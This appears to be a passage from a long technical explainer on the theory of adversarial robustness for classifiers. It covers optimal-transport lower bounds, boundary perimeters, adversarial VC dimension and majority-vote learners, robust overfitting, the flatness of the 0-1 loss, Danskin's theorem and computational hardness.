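- P₀′ and P₁′ are the same sand after an attack. The attacker can split up the sand from one point and send it to several places, but no grain can move further than ε. In the language of optimal transport, P₀′ has an ∞-Wasserstein distance of at most ε from P₀, and likewise for P₁′ and P₁.
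- The overlap is the smaller of the two amounts of sand at each place, added up over all places. It equals the error rate of the best ordinary classifier on the moved data, which predicts the label with more sand at each place and is wrong about the rest.

The minimum on the left can't be smaller than the maximum on the right, because any classifier's error under its worst attack is at least its error under any given attack, which is at least the overlap under that attack. Proving that the two are equal is harder. Because they are equal, an attacker who has to choose an attack before seeing the classifier can do as much damage as one who chooses afterwards. Frank therefore interprets the P₀′ and P₁′ that reach the maximum as optimal attacks.

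We can also use the theorem to check that a classifier is optimal by finding an attack whose overlap equals the classifier's adversarial error. For the four points, moving −0.6 and 0.2 to −0.2 creates an overlap of 1/4. The threshold t = 0 has an adversarial error of 1/4, so both the attack and the threshold are optimal.

Bhagoji and colleagues used this method to solve a case with Gaussian data. Suppose the two labels are equally common, each input is a list of numbers with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the averages are +μ for plus and −μ for minus. With no attacker, the lowest error depends only on the Euclidean length of μ. It is 2.3% if the length is 2. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of ε can shift every coordinate of each class towards the other class by ε, or all the way to 0 if its average is smaller than that. The lowest adversarial error then depends on the length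 of what remains:

| Averages for the plus label | Error with no attacker | Error at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in a single coordinate | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 in each of 100 coordinates | 2.3% | 50% |

The two problems are equally easy without an attacker. In the second, the evidence is a hundred weak clues, and the attacker can erase all of them at once. Linear classifiers are optimal here, so a more complicated model wouldn't help.

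*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) describes a similar formula for several labels. The attacker moves the sand of every class by at most ε to minimize the sum, over all places, of the largest amount that any one class has there. The ceiling is the smallest sum the attacker can reach. In the triangle with only pairwise conflicts, the attacker sends half of each point's 1/3 to each of its two meeting places. The largest amount at each of the three meeting places is then 1/6, so the ceiling is 1/2, as in the table.

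García Trillos and García Trillos also extend these bounds to other losses, including cross-entropy. In the four-point example, no classifier can give the true label a probability above 1/2 at both −0.6 and 0.2 after the worst attack. Average cross-entropy is lowest when that probability is 1/2 at each of these points and 1 at the other two, which gives (2 × 0.693)/4, or about 0.35. The best threshold in the previous section had a loss of 0.474. Someone who trains with cross-entropy can use bounds like this to see how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable. As with the 0-1 loss, ignoring the interactions between larger groups of classes reduces the computation and still gives a lower bound on the loss.

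The optimal adversarial accuracy can jump when the data change only slightly. At a budget of exactly 0.4, moving the point at 0.2 to 0.2001 raises the optimal accuracy for the four points from 3/4 to 4/4. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a three-class example in which the lowest possible error is 2/3 for one distribution but 1/3 for others arbitrarily close to it.

### The shape of the best classifier

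With two labels, let A be the region where the classifier predicts plus. Bungert and colleagues rewrite the adversarial error as

*adversarial error = clean error + ε × Per(A)*

Here ε × Per(A) is the boundary error from the previous section. Bungert and colleagues call Per(A) a perimeter because it is never negative and is submodular, meaning that the perimeters of any two regions' union and intersection add up to no more than the perimeters of the regions themselves. It also behaves like a length when the budget is small, because the boundary error then comes from a narrow strip along the decision boundary. The amount of data in this strip is roughly ε times the length of the boundary, with more weight where the data are dense. An attacker therefore has the same effect as a penalty on the boundary's length, and a good classifier has a short boundary that avoids dense areas. *Nonparametric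 Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) similarly shows that, up to constant factors, a classifier's adversarial error exceeds the Bayes classifier's error by its excess clean error plus the probability that an input is within the budget of the boundary.

Bungert and colleagues also show that the problem becomes convex if the classifier may output any value between 0 and 1 instead of a hard label. The minimum loss stays the same, and thresholding a solution at a suitable level gives an optimal classifier with hard labels. So minimising the adversarial 0-1 loss over all possible classifiers is equivalent to a problem in which every local minimum is a global minimum. This doesn't make it easy to train a neural network, because a network's output is not a convex function of its parameters.

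Several classifiers can have the lowest clean error, for example when many curves separate two clusters of points that are far apart. A small budget then favours the classifier with the shortest boundary. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves, under some conditions on the data, that the adversarial Bayes classifier approaches the Bayes classifier with the smallest perimeter as ε goes to 0.

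In October 2026, Morris and colleagues proved a limit on how far the boundary can move at a given budget ε. Inside any bounded part of the input space, the Hausdorff distance between the plus regions of the adversarial and ordinary Bayes classifiers is at most a constant times √ε if the ordinary boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. The Hausdorff distance is the furthest that any point of either region is from the other region.

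A rough calculation in two dimensions shows where these rates come from. Near the ordinary boundary, both labels are almost equally likely, so moving a smooth boundary by a small distance h increases the clean error by only about h² per unit of length. If the boundary is curved, moving it inwards shortens it by an amount proportional to h, which reduces the error added by adversarial perturbations by about εh. This reduction is larger than the increase in clean error until h is about ε. Cutting off a tip of size h at a corner affects an area of only about h², where one label is more likely than the other by about h, so the clean error increases by about h³. The shorter boundary still reduces the added error by about εh, so cutting is worthwhile until h is about √ε.

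An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε to the power 1/(d+2), where d is the number of dimensions. For an image with 3,072 pixel values and ε = 8/255, that is 0.999, which makes the bound almost uninformative. By comparison, the square root of 8/255 is 0.18. Morris and colleagues argue with examples that the new rates are the best possible. They contrast their result with earlier proofs of a severe conflict between robustness and accuracy for linear classifiers. The conflict is much milder if the classifier can have any shape. By the rough calculation above, moving a smooth boundary by about ε lowers clean accuracy by only about ε².

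It is hard to say whether this applies to photographs. The theorem assumes that the two labels have continuous densities and that the gap between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The constant in the bound typically grows with the number of dimensions, linearly if the boundary is smooth, and nobody has estimated the constant for images. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard is about 6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network, and we can't determine from the theorem how much of that difference is necessary.

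## Does the best fit to the training data give the best adversarial accuracy on new data?

It doesn't always. For some sets of classifiers, minimising the adversarial 0-1 loss on the training data gives poor adversarial accuracy on new data, however large the training set is. For others, such as linear classifiers, the best fit's adversarial accuracy approaches the best possible as the training set grows.

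If the choice of classifier is unrestricted, memorising the training data minimises the training loss. No possible image is within 8/255 of two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels. A program could therefore give each training image's label to everything within 8/255 of it and label everything else "cat". This program would have 100% adversarial accuracy on the training images, and so minimise the loss, but its accuracy on new images would be about 10%.

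### Linear classifiers

Learning theory measures the size of a class (the set of allowed classifiers) by its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold labels the left of two points plus and the right one minus. Linear classifiers with d inputs have a VC dimension of d + 1. Without an attacker, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. With enough data, the training error is close to the error on new data for every classifier in the class at once, so the best fit is nearly the best classifier in the class.

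Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, extended this to attacks. Their adversarial VC dimension D is the largest number of labelled points on which the class can produce every pattern of adversarial 0-1 losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the exact minimiser's adversarial error is within g of the lowest in the class if the number of training examples is at least

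*C × (D × log(D/g) + log(1/δ)) / g²*

where C is the same constant for every class. For linear classifiers, D is d + 1, exactly as without an attacker. To see why, take an ℓ∞ attacker and scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. The attack then lowers every margin by exactly ε, so a point survives if its margin is above ε instead of above 0. This moves the cut-off but gives the classifier no extra freedom to fit the data.

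For other classes, D can be much larger than the VC dimension. In another example from Cullina and colleagues, each classifier labels one point of a d-dimensional grid plus and all the others minus. The VC dimension is 1, since no classifier labels two points plus. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 can use the plus point to cause errors on many minus points around it. In two dimensions, a plus at (0, 0) causes errors on both (−1, 1) and (1, −1), a plus at (0, 1) only on (−1, 1), a plus at (1, 0) only on (1, −1), and a plus at (1, 1) on neither. These cases cover every possible pattern of errors on the two points. The same construction works for d points in d dimensions, so D is at least d. The guarantee above then requires much more data, although this alone doesn't prove that learning fails.

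### A class where the best fit fails

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that exactly minimising the adversarial 0-1 loss can fail to learn. This method is proper, meaning that it always outputs a member of the class. They constructed a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 on which every proper learning algorithm fails against an ordinary attacker with a fixed budget, even though some member of the class makes no adversarial errors.

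For a training set of n examples, the construction works as follows:

- Take 3n points, all with the label plus, so far apart that the attacker can't move any two of them to the same place.
- Each classifier picks n of these points and has a "hole" near each one, which is a single location within the budget that it labels minus. It labels everything else plus, including the 3n points themselves.
- The class has one classifier for every choice of n points, and no two classifiers have a hole at the same location.
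- The data come from only 2n of the 3n points, with equal probability. The learner doesn't know which ones.

The class has VC dimension at most 1. To label two locations in every possible way, it would need one classifier that labels both minus and another that labels the first minus and the second plus. Both would have a hole at the first location, but no two classifiers in the construction have a hole at the same location.

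One classifier has all its holes near the n points that never occur, so its adversarial error is 0. Finding it requires knowing which points never occur, but the training data include at most n of the 2n points that do. The learner can rule out classifiers with holes near the training points, but all the remaining classifiers fit the training data perfectly.

Suppose n = 2 and the learner has seen points 1 and 2 out of six. Six classifiers have both of their holes near points 3 to 6, and all six have a training loss of 0. The data also include two of the points 3 to 6, and every pair is equally likely. Whichever of the six classifiers the learner picks, the chances are:

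| Holes near points that occur | Probability | Adversarial error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 0% |
| 1 | 4/6 | 25% |
| 2 | 1/6 | 50% |

The average error is 25%. Montasser and colleagues proved that, for every n, some choice of the 2n points gives any proper learner an adversarial error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. To build a single class that rules out success at every sample size, they combined infinitely many such constructions, one for each n, and made each classifier wrong on the points of all the other constructions.

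Measuring clean accuracy does not detect this failure in one construction, because all its classifiers label the points correctly when there is no attack. The holes resemble the adversarial examples of real networks, but Montasser and colleagues designed this class for the proof and left open whether the same failure occurs for any realistic class of neural networks.

### Majority votes

An improper learner, which may output a classifier from outside the class, can solve this problem by taking the majority vote of any three classifiers from the construction. Since no two have a hole at the same location, at least two of the three predict plus everywhere, so the majority vote has no adversarial errors.

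Montasser and colleagues proved that some majority vote works for every class with a finite VC dimension and for every attacker. When a member of the class has no adversarial errors, their algorithm has these steps:

1. For every small subset of the training set, with a size proportional to the VC dimension, find a classifier in the class with no adversarial errors on that subset.
2. List all perturbed versions of the training examples. Versions of the same label that all the classifiers from step 1 treat identically count as one, so the list is finite.
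3. Pick a classifier that is wrong on less than a third of the list, then give more weight to the items it got wrong and pick again. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the picked classifiers are right on every item.
4. Keep a small selection of these classifiers that still has a correct majority on every item.

The vote has no adversarial errors on the training set, but neither does the memorising program at the start of this section. The difference is that a small number k of training examples determines the whole vote. If its adversarial error on new data were above g, it would get the other n − k examples right with a probability of at most (1 − g)^(n−k), and there are at most n^k possible votes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial error is therefore at most

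*(k × ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k)*

For k = 100, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1.2%.

The number of examples needed for an adversarial error of g is roughly the VC dimension times the dual VC dimension, divided by g. The dual VC dimension is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers swapped. For linear classifiers it is proportional to the VC dimension, but in the worst case it is exponential in the VC dimension. If every classifier in the class makes some adversarial errors, the algorithm needs more data, and the divisor is g² instead of g.

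The amount of computation is a much bigger problem. Step 1 needs about nᵈ exact minimisations, where n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension. For 50,000 examples and a VC dimension of 10, that is roughly 10⁴⁷ minimisations. Montasser and colleagues don't propose the algorithm for practical use, but they suggest that researchers consider ensembles instead of a single best fit.

### How much data is enough?

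Learning can require more data when there is an attacker, even if the best fit eventually works. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues for two round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. Ordinary learning needs a fixed number of samples whatever d is, while robust learning needs at least on the order of √d / log d. This is consistent with the result for linear classifiers, which concerns the hardest possible distribution, because the Gaussian clouds are unusually easy to learn without an attacker and the attack removes part of that advantage.

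Morris and colleagues studied an exact minimiser that may label the training points in any way it likes. It can't memorise if the data are dense enough. Giving a stray minus point its own label then causes an adversarial error on every plus point within ε of it. With enough samples, the minimiser's boundary is as close to the ordinary Bayes boundary as their bounds for unlimited data promise. The number of samples that they require grows roughly as ε^(−3d/2) if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and slightly faster than ε^(−2d) for the stronger bound on smooth boundaries. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a budget of 8/255 gives:

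| Number of inputs d | Samples, boundary with corners | Samples, smooth boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 4 × 10²² | 10³⁰ |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | about 10⁶⁹²⁸ | about 10⁹²³⁷ |

These sample sizes are sufficient but may not be necessary. Morris and colleagues think about ε^(−d) samples might be enough for smooth boundaries, but that is still about 10⁴⁶¹⁹ samples for CIFAR-10. We therefore learn nothing useful from the theorem about networks trained on 50,000 images. It also bounds the position of the boundary rather than adversarial accuracy.

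*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, bounds the loss directly but replaces the hard limit on attack distance with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance, such as (distance/ε)². When the input dimension d is at least three, the expected excess loss of the best fit to n samples is at most a constant times n^(−1/d). Halving this bound takes 2^d times as many samples. If the data have a lower effective dimension, that dimension replaces d, but even at 20, halving the bound takes about a million times as many samples.

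The paper also proves central limit theorems for the lowest loss on the training data. Under suitable conditions, this loss varies between training sets with a normal distribution whose spread is proportional to 1/√n. This spread shrinks much faster than the bound on the excess loss, so two training sets can give nearly the same minimum loss even if both losses are far from the minimum for the whole data distribution. Centring the theorem on that minimum requires adding random noise to the inputs, and the result then applies to the noisy data.

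### Robust overfitting

None of these theorems predicts what happens to a neural network during adversarial training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in experiments that adversarial accuracy on new data peaks partway through training and then falls, while adversarial accuracy on the training data keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after they first reduced the step size of gradient descent, at epoch 100 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

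The table gives their results on new data for ℓ∞ attacks. The budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others. SVHN contains images of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Data set | Adversarial accuracy, peak | Adversarial accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, peak | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
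| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

"Peak" means the moment of highest adversarial accuracy in both cases. On the three smaller data sets, clean accuracy rose slightly while adversarial accuracy fell by about 7 or 8 percentage points, so someone who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed the drop. The final ImageNet figures are less certain because they varied a lot between epochs.

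The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the version of a ResNet-18 that was most accurate on them under attack. Its adversarial accuracy on the test images was 53.1%, almost the same as the best version's 53.3%. Training to the end with other common remedies gave between 44.8% and 52.9%. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier did clearly better, at 59.8%.

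TRADES had seemed a large improvement over standard adversarial training mainly because its published result came from a network whose training was stopped near its peak accuracy. With the same network design and attack, standard adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% adversarial accuracy, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES.

Robust overfitting shows that further training can lower a network's adversarial 0-1 loss on the training data while making it do worse on new data. It doesn't directly test the exact minimiser of that loss, because these networks were trained with cross-entropy.

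### What causes robust overfitting?

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attribute this overfitting to the labels. A perturbed image keeps its original label, although the perturbation may have made it more ambiguous. If the right label for a perturbed image is "cat" with a probability of only 90%, then always training on "cat" is like having 10% wrong labels. To test this, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once and then trained a network on them without further attacks. With large perturbations, the network overfitted strongly. Networks trained on images with random noise didn't overfit, even at a much larger noise level, so changing the inputs is not enough to cause overfitting.

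Label noise would also explain why robust overfitting is weaker at small perturbation budgets. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports weaker overfitting at a budget of 2/255. Dong and colleagues trained for far longer than usual and found that the adversarial error of a large network starts to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Ordinarily trained networks show the same pattern when many of their training labels are wrong.

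Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, instead point to images that a network can't learn robustly. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks with six methods and looked for training images that all 60 misclassified when each was at its peak. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest design. Since large networks learn most of these images, bad labels can't be the whole explanation.

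Lee and Chung proved how such images can do harm in a simplified two-layer network. The network can't represent the feature that identifies them, so it can only reduce its loss on them by memorising their random noise. Eventually the memorised noise overwhelms the useful features. This happens when a second network, the teacher, labels these images confidently, but not when the teacher is uncertain about them. In their experiments on real images, the teacher's uncertainty about such images predicted the trained network's robustness well.

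*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model. In this model, adding hard training examples raises clean accuracy on new hard examples but lowers adversarial accuracy on them. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) also blames memorising labels that allow no uncertainty, and shows that deep networks can fit adversarial examples even when the labels are random.

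These explanations are compatible, and both support using less confident labels for difficult images. They don't establish how much of the problem comes from the data and how much from the network. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting at every network width they tried, although wider networks reached a higher peak adversarial accuracy. The surrogate loss may also matter, since *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that robust overfitting disappears when the attacker targets the margin instead of cross-entropy.

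## Why can the 0-1 loss not be minimised by ordinary gradient descent?

Gradient descent fails on the adversarial 0-1 loss because, for any finite training set, the loss has a slope of 0 at almost every setting of the parameters. The algorithm changes each parameter by an amount proportional to the slope, so the parameters stay at their starting values.

### Flat stretches and jumps

In the four-point example, every threshold from −0.3 up to −0.1 has an adversarial accuracy of 2/4, although the best possible is 3/4. The loss is therefore constant at 1/2 around −0.2, so its slope there is 0. Starting from −0.2 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent computes −0.2 − 0.1 × 0 = −0.2, and any other step size gives the same result. A slope of 0 does not indicate a minimum here, because the slope is 0 at every threshold except the four where the accuracy changes, whether the accuracy is 2/4 or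 3/4.

At those four thresholds, the slope doesn't exist. When t reaches −0.1, the loss drops from 1/2 to 1/4 all at once. The slope measured across a gap of width h around the drop is −0.25/h, which is −2.5 for a gap of 0.1 and −250 for a gap of 0.001. By comparison, the average worst-case cross-entropy has a slope of about −0.015 at t = −0.2, so gradient descent on cross-entropy would move the threshold to the right. (It would stop at about −0.125, just short of the jump.)

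The same thing happens in a neural network with millions of parameters. For two labels, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, write the adversarial 0-1 loss as

*loss = 1[m(θ) ≤ 0], where m(θ) is the lowest margin within the budget*

The lowest margin, m(θ), usually changes gradually with θ and has a useful gradient. But the chain rule multiplies this gradient by the slope of the indicator 1[...], which is 0 unless m(θ) is exactly 0. Frank gives this as the reason gradient methods can't minimise the 0-1 loss on a training set.

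With n training examples, the average 0-1 loss can take only n + 1 values. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, any change to the parameters either leaves the loss the same or changes it by at least 0.00002. More data would make the jumps smaller, but the loss would still be flat between them.

### The attacker gets no direction either

The attacker searches over inputs instead of parameters, but the 0-1 loss is just as flat as a function of the inputs. Suppose the threshold is t = 0 and the attacker wants to cause an error on the plus point 0.2. The loss is 1 for perturbations from −0.5 to −0.2 and 0 for all others within the budget. An attacker who follows the gradient from δ = 0 doesn't move, because the slope there is 0.

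In this case the attacker could guess, because 30% of the allowed perturbations work. Guessing almost never works when there are many inputs. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, all with a weight of 1, and a point has a margin of 500ε. The worst ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by 3,072ε, so it succeeds. If the attacker instead moves each input up or down by ε at random, the margin typically changes by only about 55ε (the square root of 3,072 times ε). The chance of lowering it by at least 500ε is less than one in a billion billion. The 0-1 loss is 0 for every failed guess, however close it came, so the attacker can't use failed guesses to improve the next one.

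Robey and colleagues point out that the discontinuity of the 0-1 loss makes it hard both to find adversarial examples and to train on them. The attacker can maximise something smoother instead, such as cross-entropy or the negative of the margin, but the defender's 0-1 loss still has no slope to descend. For the four points, we know the worst attack exactly, but the 0-1 loss on the moved points is still 1/2 for every threshold near −0.2.

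### Danskin's theorem

Adversarial training with any loss requires the gradient of a maximum over perturbations, and the worst perturbation may change when the parameters change. The usual method ignores this change by finding the worst perturbation for the current parameters, holding it fixed, and differentiating the loss with respect to the parameters.

Mądry and colleagues justify this method with a theorem that Danskin published in 1966. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one example with the perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be its largest value over all allowed δ. The theorem has three conditions:

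- The set of allowed perturbations is compact, which for an ordinary perturbation budget means that it is bounded and includes its edge.
- For every δ, the loss g has a gradient with respect to θ.
- This gradient changes continuously with θ and δ.

Under these conditions, φ is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any θ it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in θ. Its slope in a direction h is

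*φ′(θ; h) = the largest value of h · ∇g(θ, δ) over all worst perturbations δ*

where ∇g is the gradient with respect to θ. If there is only one worst perturbation, φ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals ∇g at that perturbation. The attacker's reaction then makes no difference to the slope, so the usual method is correct.

The 0-1 loss satisfies only the condition on the set of perturbations. For a fixed perturbation, the loss jumps when the threshold passes the perturbed point, so it has no gradient there. This can happen even where the worst-case loss is flat. At t = −0.2, the perturbation δ = −0.4 moves the point 0.2 exactly onto the threshold, where the classifier wrongly labels it minus. This error makes δ one of the worst perturbations, but any lower threshold would label the moved point correctly. The loss for this perturbation therefore jumps at t = −0.2, and the formula above has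 no gradient to use. The theorem's conclusion also fails, because the adversarial 0-1 loss jumps, which a locally Lipschitz function can't do.

Versions of the theorem with weaker assumptions don't cover the 0-1 loss either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* includes one for losses that are convex in the parameters and continuous in the perturbation, and the 0-1 loss is neither. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a version that only requires the loss to be locally Lipschitz. This is useful for networks built from ReLUs (units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise), whose losses have kinks. Mądry and colleagues had assumed that training would never land exactly on a kink. The 0-1 loss has jumps, so it is not locally Lipschitz.

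All these versions require finding the worst perturbation. For example, suppose the loss is g = θδ, where δ can be anything from −1 to 1. At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, and the slope with respect to θ is 1. If the attack gets stuck at δ = 0, the slope is 0, so the defender leaves θ unchanged even though lowering it would reduce the worst-case loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns of this possibility, which matters in practice because attacks on deep networks are rarely guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

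### Ties between perturbations

Even with a smooth loss and a perfect attack, a step against the gradient at a worst perturbation can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from Danskin's theorem that a small enough step against any such nonzero gradient lowers this loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false when several perturbations are equally bad. The proof by Mądry and colleagues established that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but a step in the opposite direction may not lower it, because it may raise the loss at another of the worst perturbations.

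In a lecture on the work of Robey and colleagues, Volkan Cevher, a co-author of both papers, illustrated the error with the loss θδ from above. The worst-case loss is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every perturbation gives the same loss. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so the defender lowers θ below 0 and the worst-case loss rises.

In Cevher's example θ = 0 is already the best choice, so no step could have helped. With two parameters, the same error can occur when a better step is available. Suppose two perturbations have the losses 1 + 2a + b and 1 − 2a + b, and training starts at a = b = 0:

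| Step | Loss at first perturbation | Loss at second perturbation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Against the first gradient, step size 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Lower b by 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A smaller step size doesn't solve the problem, because following the first gradient with a step size of s gives a worst-case loss of 1 + 3s.

Latorre and colleagues propose a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several adversarial examples for each input and looks for the direction that reduces the largest of their losses fastest. In the table, that direction is to lower b alone. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than the standard method and made the network robust faster early in training. But to match the theory, the experiment left out ReLUs and batch normalisation (a common way to rescale the signals inside a network). For networks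 with both, the standard method did better, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain why. So the counterexample disproves the theoretical justification for the standard method, but it doesn't show that the error reduces accuracy much in practice.

How much this matters depends on how often ties occur. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) calls the assumption of a unique worst perturbation too strong for most real situations. Cevher's lecture includes evidence for this, in which attacks on the same image from different starting points ended at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. Because these are near ties and not exact ones, a tiny step against the gradient at the worst perturbation would still lower the worst-case loss, but a step of ordinary size might not. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024)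 describes how, after an update, a different perturbation can have a higher loss than the worst one had before.

With the 0-1 loss, perturbations of an image usually tie exactly for the highest loss. Every perturbation that causes an error has a loss of 1, and if none can cause an error, they all have a loss of 0. DDi would not help, because nearly all the gradients it could combine are 0.

Smooth losses have a milder form of the same irregularity. When one worst perturbation replaces another, the worst-case loss can have a kink, as |θ| does at 0. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, proved that if a network's scores are smooth enough, its worst-case cross-entropy changes gradually with the parameters, but the gradient can change suddenly. Their bound on this change is larger when the two perturbations are further apart.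 Gradient descent can often cope with kinks because the slopes on both sides still contain information about how to reduce the loss, whereas the slope is 0 on both sides of a jump in the 0-1 loss.

### The slope that samples miss

The 0-1 loss can have a useful slope if we average it over a continuous distribution instead of a finite training set. Suppose the two labels are equally common, the plus points have a normal distribution with mean 1, the minus points have one with mean −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The classifier again predicts plus above a threshold t, and the budget is ε = 0.5. The attacker causes an error on every plus point up to t + 0.5 and every minus point above t − 0.5. If Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, the average adversarial 0-1 loss is

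*½ × Φ(t − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − Φ(t + 0.5))*

This is a smooth function of t, with a minimum of 30.9% at t = 0. At t = 0.3 the loss is 31.6% and the slope is about 0.05, so gradient descent on this function would move the threshold left, toward the minimum.

If we draw 1,000 points from the distribution, each plus point x adds a jump to the loss at t = x − 0.5, and each minus point adds one at t = x + 0.5. The slope is 0 between jumps, and the probability that a jump falls exactly at t = 0.3 is 0, so the average loss has a slope of 0 there with probability 1. A larger sample brings the loss closer to the smooth curve, but the slope between jumps is still 0, much as a staircase with tiny steps can follow a ramp closely while every step stays level.

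Averaging the loss first and then differentiating therefore gives 0.05, while differentiating first and then averaging gives 0. The two orders give the same result if each example's loss changes gradually with t and its slope stays within a fixed bound. Cross-entropy meets this condition here, but the 0-1 loss doesn't. Neural network training depends on the two orders agreeing, because it computes gradients on small random batches and relies on them being right on average.

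To see where the slope of 0.05 comes from, take 100,000 points and move the threshold from 0.30 to 0.31. About 196 plus points lie between 0.80 and 0.81, and the attacker can now cause errors on them. About 144 minus points lie between −0.20 and −0.19, and they become safe. The classifier makes about 50 more errors, or 0.0005 of the total, for a move of 0.01. In general,

*slope = ½ × (density of plus points at t + ε − density of minus points at t − ε)*

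In *Adversarial Classification*, García Trillos and Murray (2020) derived this kind of formula for classifiers on a line and extended it to more dimensions. The slope depends only on the data exactly ε from the decision boundary, on the side where each label is correct. At the best threshold, the two labels' densities at these points, each weighted by how common the label is, must be equal, because otherwise a small shift of the threshold would reduce the loss. In the example, both weighted densities are 0.352 at t = 0.

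García Trillos and Murray use this condition to find the best classifier without minimising anything. They start from the Bayes classifier and solve a differential equation that describes how its boundary moves as the budget grows from 0. In their example, the plus points have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the minus points have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the labels are equally common. The Bayes classifier predicts plus between about −2.57 and 1.24. At a budget of 0.1, the limits move to about −2.83 and 1.31. They proved that for data on a line, under mild assumptions, the method gives an optimal classifier for small enough budgets.

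For photographs, nobody knows the densities, and a training set contains practically no images at a distance of exactly ε from the boundary. Any method that estimates the slope from samples must therefore use images in a wider band around that distance or smooth the loss in some other way.

### Computational hardness

A flat loss can be easy to minimise. For a threshold t on a line, we can list the values of t where the loss jumps and test one threshold in each gap, which takes little time even for millions of points. The squared error of a single ReLU has no jumps, but *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that finding the weights that minimise it is NP-hard. This means that no algorithm, with or without gradients, can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

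Without an attacker, fast algorithms can find a linear classifier that labels every training example correctly, if one exists. If none exists, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, proved that even a very poor approximation is NP-hard to find in the worst case. Suppose each input is a list of bits, and a rule such as "plus if bits 3, 8 and 20 are all 1" is right on 99% of the examples. Such a rule is a linear classifier. It is still NP-hard to find any linear classifier that is right on 51%, although always predicting the more common label is right on at least 50%. The same holds with any fixed percentage below 100% in place of 99%, and any fixed percentage above 50% in place of 51%.

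The adversarial 0-1 loss includes the ordinary one as the case ε = 0, so minimising it is at least as hard in general. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, studied how much of the problem remains tractable for linear classifiers. The table combines their results with earlier ones that they cite, for inputs of length at most 1 in the attacker's norm:

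| Data and goal | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Some linear classifier has no adversarial errors; find one | Polynomial time |
| As above, but with some labels flipped at random | Polynomial time |
| Any data; find the lowest adversarial 0-1 loss | Intractable |
| Any data; allow 10% more errors and a 10% smaller budget, ℓ2 attacker | Time grows exponentially with 1/ε² but polynomially with the number of inputs d |
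| The same for an ℓ∞ attacker | Time grows roughly as d to a power proportional to 1/ε² |

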